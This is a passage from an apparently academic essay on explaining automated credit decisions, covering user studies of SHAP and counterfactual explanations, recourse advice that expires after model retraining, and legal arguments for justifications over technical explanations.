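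Four to nine opinions per method are too few to rank the methods, but the experts' complaints about what was missing are more useful. The experts themselves found the charts hard to read and wanted plain text alongside them. Several doubted that an average bank customer could understand them, and one doubted that an average customer exists. Legal explanations often have to assume one, though, and Sovrano and colleagues note that the law may let a company address an "average" customer instead of tailoring its explanation to each person. Two interviewees argued strongly that the bank should add a justification. Another said that a lawyer would care mainly about whether an efficient procedure existed, regardless of how well anyone understood the rules. These two gaps match the two rows of the first table that neither kind of explanation fills.

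### What people without training can do with an explanation

Experts can only guess how customers would cope with explanations of AI decisions. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) asked 400 adults in France to imagine that an AI system had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. A quarter got no explanation, and the rest got a points-based scorecard, SHAP values or counterfactuals. They rated how well they could now change their application, then took a test with two questions on each topic.

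| Measure | No explanation | Scorecard | SHAP | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt able to change the application (1 to 7) | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Knew how to change it (right answers out of 2) | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Knew whether an input had helped or hurt (out of 2) | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Could predict the effect of other changes (out of 2) | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

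People who saw SHAP values felt better able to change their application, but they did hardly any better than people who saw no explanation. The values showed which facts had counted against them but not how changing those facts would affect the decision. Counterfactuals did help people change the application, but made them worse at predicting anything else. John-Mathews suggests that counterfactuals draw attention to the few inputs they mention, and that a company could use them to keep people from noticing the other inputs.

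The right answer to one of his questions was that applicants had to ask for €3,500 instead of €1,500 to improve their chances. Most people would guess the opposite, which probably accounts for part of the very low score without an explanation. A customer might well want to contest such a rule, and the scorecard would have let her see it. But John-Mathews did not test whether people could recognise an unfair refusal. He had begun a second experiment on that, in which the system refused applicants simply because they were women.

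Later experiments give less support to counterfactuals. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared point counterfactuals, which name a single value such as savings of $14,000, with interval counterfactuals, which give a range. Only interval counterfactuals significantly improved people's understanding of the model compared with no explanation. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people judged loan applications with an AI's help. Those who saw counterfactuals understood the AI's information less well than those who saw only its output, and understood the explanation less well than those who saw feature attributions. These users were judging other people's applications, so an applicant who knows her own finances might do better.

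Companies and agencies can also have a language model write the letter. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested 20 language models on requests denied under seven sets of rules. Even the most capable models gave worse advice as the number of independent reasons for a denial grew. Suppose a benefits office turns down a claimant because her savings are above the limit and because she has not proved her address. A letter that mentions only the savings gives a true reason, but if she acts on it, the office will turn her down again. The models did much better when they reasoned first or the prompt asked for every rule that applied. Even so, counterfactual advice that passed the study's main test worked exactly as written in only 59% to 64% of cases.

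These experiments measure understanding and the quality of advice. None of them followed real applicants to see how many complained, how many won, and whether the explanation affected the result. Court cases about access to explanations do not provide this evidence either. The judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* was about what the credit agency had to tell CK, not whether the phone company had been wrong to refuse her.

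A regulator could collect the missing figures by having a lender send a fuller letter to a randomly chosen half of its refused applicants, then counting the complaints, corrected records and reversed refusals in each group. A higher share of reversals among everyone sent the fuller letter would be much better evidence that it helped than a rise in complaints, which a confusing letter can also cause.

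### Why advice can expire

An applicant who follows the bank's advice usually reapplies months or years later, and by then the bank may have retrained its model on newer data. She can use the Explanation Cards of Günther and colleagues to check whether advice will still hold if her circumstances change, but only under the model the bank uses now.

Advice to rejected applicants can itself lead to a model change that makes the advice obsolete. Suppose a bank lends only to groups in which it expects at least 80% of people to repay. Of 100 borrowers with a savings account, 90 repaid. The bank expects only 70% of people without an account to repay, so it refuses them and advises them to open one. The next 200 applicants do so and get their loans. Opening an account has not changed their income or habits, so only 140 of them repay. Of the bank's 300 borrowers with savings accounts, 230, or 77%,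 have now repaid. The bank retrains its model, and a savings account is no longer enough to qualify. The next applicant to follow the old advice is refused again, and careful savers who would have qualified before are now refused too.

The advice failed because it improved people's scores without making them more likely to repay. If the bank had advised them to pay off an expensive debt, and doing so had raised their repayment rate to 90%, 270 of the 300 would have repaid and the rule would have held.

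*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) analyses this problem in general. Recourse means an action that would get someone a different decision, and recourse is performatively valid if it still works after the model has adapted to the people who took it. The paper compares three kinds:

| Kind of advice | What it aims at | Does it survive retraining? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard counterfactual | The smallest change that alters the model's decision | It can fail |
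| Causal recourse | The same decision, allowing for the effects of one change on other inputs | It can fail |
| Improvement-focused recourse | A real improvement in the applicant's qualification | Yes, under a broad range of conditions |

The paper therefore advises lenders to recommend only actions that would actually make the applicant more likely to repay. To do this, lenders have to know what causes people to repay, which is much harder to establish than what predicts it. The paper's results cover only a single round of advice and retraining, whereas people may apply for loans many times.

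A bank could remove the risk for the applicant by promising to approve anyone who follows its advice within a year. In the savings account example, the bank would then have to keep lending to a group in which only 70% repay, so it would have a strong reason to give better advice.

A complaint about the original refusal is no weaker once the advice has expired, because it depends on the model and data the bank used at the time. But advice can distract people from complaining. If the woman who took parental leave spends a year trying to meet the bank's definition of a steady job, she may miss the deadline for challenging a decision that was wrong from the start.

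### Justification in place of a technical explanation

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that people refused a loan need a justification, and that technical explanations alone create a "regulatory fiction" in which lenders comply on paper without helping anyone. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and the reasons that support it. A judge's mood may influence a ruling, but the judgment gives the losing party the facts, the law and an argument that connects them. Górski thinks SHAP values are more like the mood, because they describe what influenced a decision rather than justify it. When he showed lawyers the output of such methods in earlier research, they were unsure what to do with it.

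He wants the bank to set out the facts of the case, the legal and contractual provisions it relied on, and a chain of reasoning that the applicant or a supervisor can follow. He compares a bank that buys a score from a credit agency to a court that hears an expert witness. The court may accept the expert's opinion, but in its judgment it has to say more than that an expert decided.

Górski thinks the Consumer Credit Directive already requires this, since it entitles borrowers to learn the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic. Guidelines that the European Data Protection Board endorses also recommend telling people why the company considers each category of data pertinent, which is a step from explanation towards justification. Courts have often required less. In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam held that a company had to disclose only the weight of each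 factor across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. The later ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires more, but it does not require the bank to defend the procedure it applied.

A justification may have nothing to do with the real reason for a decision. Suppose the model refused an applicant mainly because of her neighbourhood, but the bank's letter cites a clause in its lending policy about gaps in employment. The clause exists and she has a gap, so the refusal follows from the policy, but the bank has lent to other people with the same gap. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, with a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate. Without a reliable link to the scoring model, this would make it very easy to produce convincing letters that give the wrong reason.

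In a 2016 case that Górski mentions, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted that the makers of COMPAS could keep its workings secret from a defendant, because the sentence had a separate rationale. Even if that rationale was sound, the defendant cannot find out how much the score added to it while the workings stay secret.

The comparison with judges also leaves out that their written reasons matter because a judgment can be overturned if its reasons fail on appeal. A bank's justification would matter in a similar way if the bank were bound by it. If an applicant disproved the stated ground, the bank would have to reverse the refusal or decide again, and could not defend the old decision on a new ground. An examiner could also check the stated ground by rerunning the model with the disputed entry corrected. If the result was still a refusal, the letter must have left something out.

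Górski is therefore right about what the applicant should receive, but someone else still needs the technical explanation to check the justification. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) gives further reasons to keep the technical explanation. It examines European and German rules on data protection, company directors, product safety and liability, and concludes that each field needs explanations with different properties. Existing methods fall short, above all in matching the model correctly and in indicating how certain their explanations are. A justification cannot correct either fault, because a bank that misunderstands its model will give the wrong reasons in good faith.

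Fresz and colleagues' example of company directors resembles Górski's expert witness. A director who follows an AI system's recommendation remains solely responsible for the decision and has to prove that he took proper care if it harms the company. Some legal scholars think a black box is acceptable if the company monitors it well and its results are correct, while others think a director who cannot explain the recommendation has decided without a basis. Fresz and colleagues think the director has to check whether the recommendation is plausible, so he needs some account of why the system made it. A loan officer who has to sign a justification is in much the same position.

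*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) explores a middle way, in which the system presents its result as arguments for and against, so that a lawyer can challenge a particular step. Its hypothesis is that this form suits legal decisions best. The form fits a system that actually decides by weighing arguments. For a scoring model, a separate program would have to write the arguments afterwards, and an examiner would have to check them against the model like any other justification.

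### Whether explanations displace responsibility

A bank can give reasons for a decision without addressing who should answer for it. Powell (2021) worked with designers of algorithms and concluded in *Explanations as governance?* that governing such systems through explanations can create a dangerous paradox. Being able to give or receive an explanation reassures experts and makes it seem legitimate to rely on the systems even more, while nobody takes responsibility for understanding the social context or deciding what the public interest requires.

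The bank's engineers could show accurate SHAP charts to the compliance department, which could pass them on to the regulator. They would all know that "no steady job" lowered the women's scores, but they might never ask whether parental leave should count as a break in employment. Some of the experts whom State and colleagues interviewed saw explanations partly as a way for a bank to profit from being seen as fair. A bank with that motive could still give good explanations, but it could also come to value the reassurance they provide more than the complaints they make possible.

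The main reply to Powell is that a duty to give reasons changes what decision-makers do before anyone complains. A bank that knows it must write "we refused you because you took parental leave" will probably drop that rule before sending any letters. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Górski cites, opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discrimination against families, and officials relied on the results without further insight into them. If those officials had been required to write down a specific reason for each family, some would at least have noticed that they didn't have one.

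*Enabling contestation*, a dissertation on AI in the courts, develops this reply, noting that trade secrets and security concerns can block an explanation once someone asks for it. It therefore argues that courts should take technical and organisational measures while a system is being developed, so that people can contest its results later. On this view, the right to an explanation is a requirement for the system's design as well as a procedure to follow once it is built.

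Some evidence suggests that legal duties have this effect. Górski cites research on banks which found that law is one of the main reasons they adopt internal rules on explainability. Górski also cites a survey of AI in legal practice, which indicated that effectiveness comes first where no duty exists. Banks also tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough, but according to the research on banks, they use the readability of those models mostly to improve them, not to inform customers. The duty may therefore make a bank's engineers more careful without giving refused applicants much they can use to contest the decision, and the research does not show that decisions became fairer.

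How well the duty works in advance also depends on how specific the reasons have to be. A bank that is allowed to write "no steady job" can send that letter to all nine women without noticing how its software treats parental leave. A letter that gave the full rule and named the committee that approved it would be harder to send without thinking. It would also meet part of Powell's objection, because the applicant could ask the people who chose the rule to defend it.
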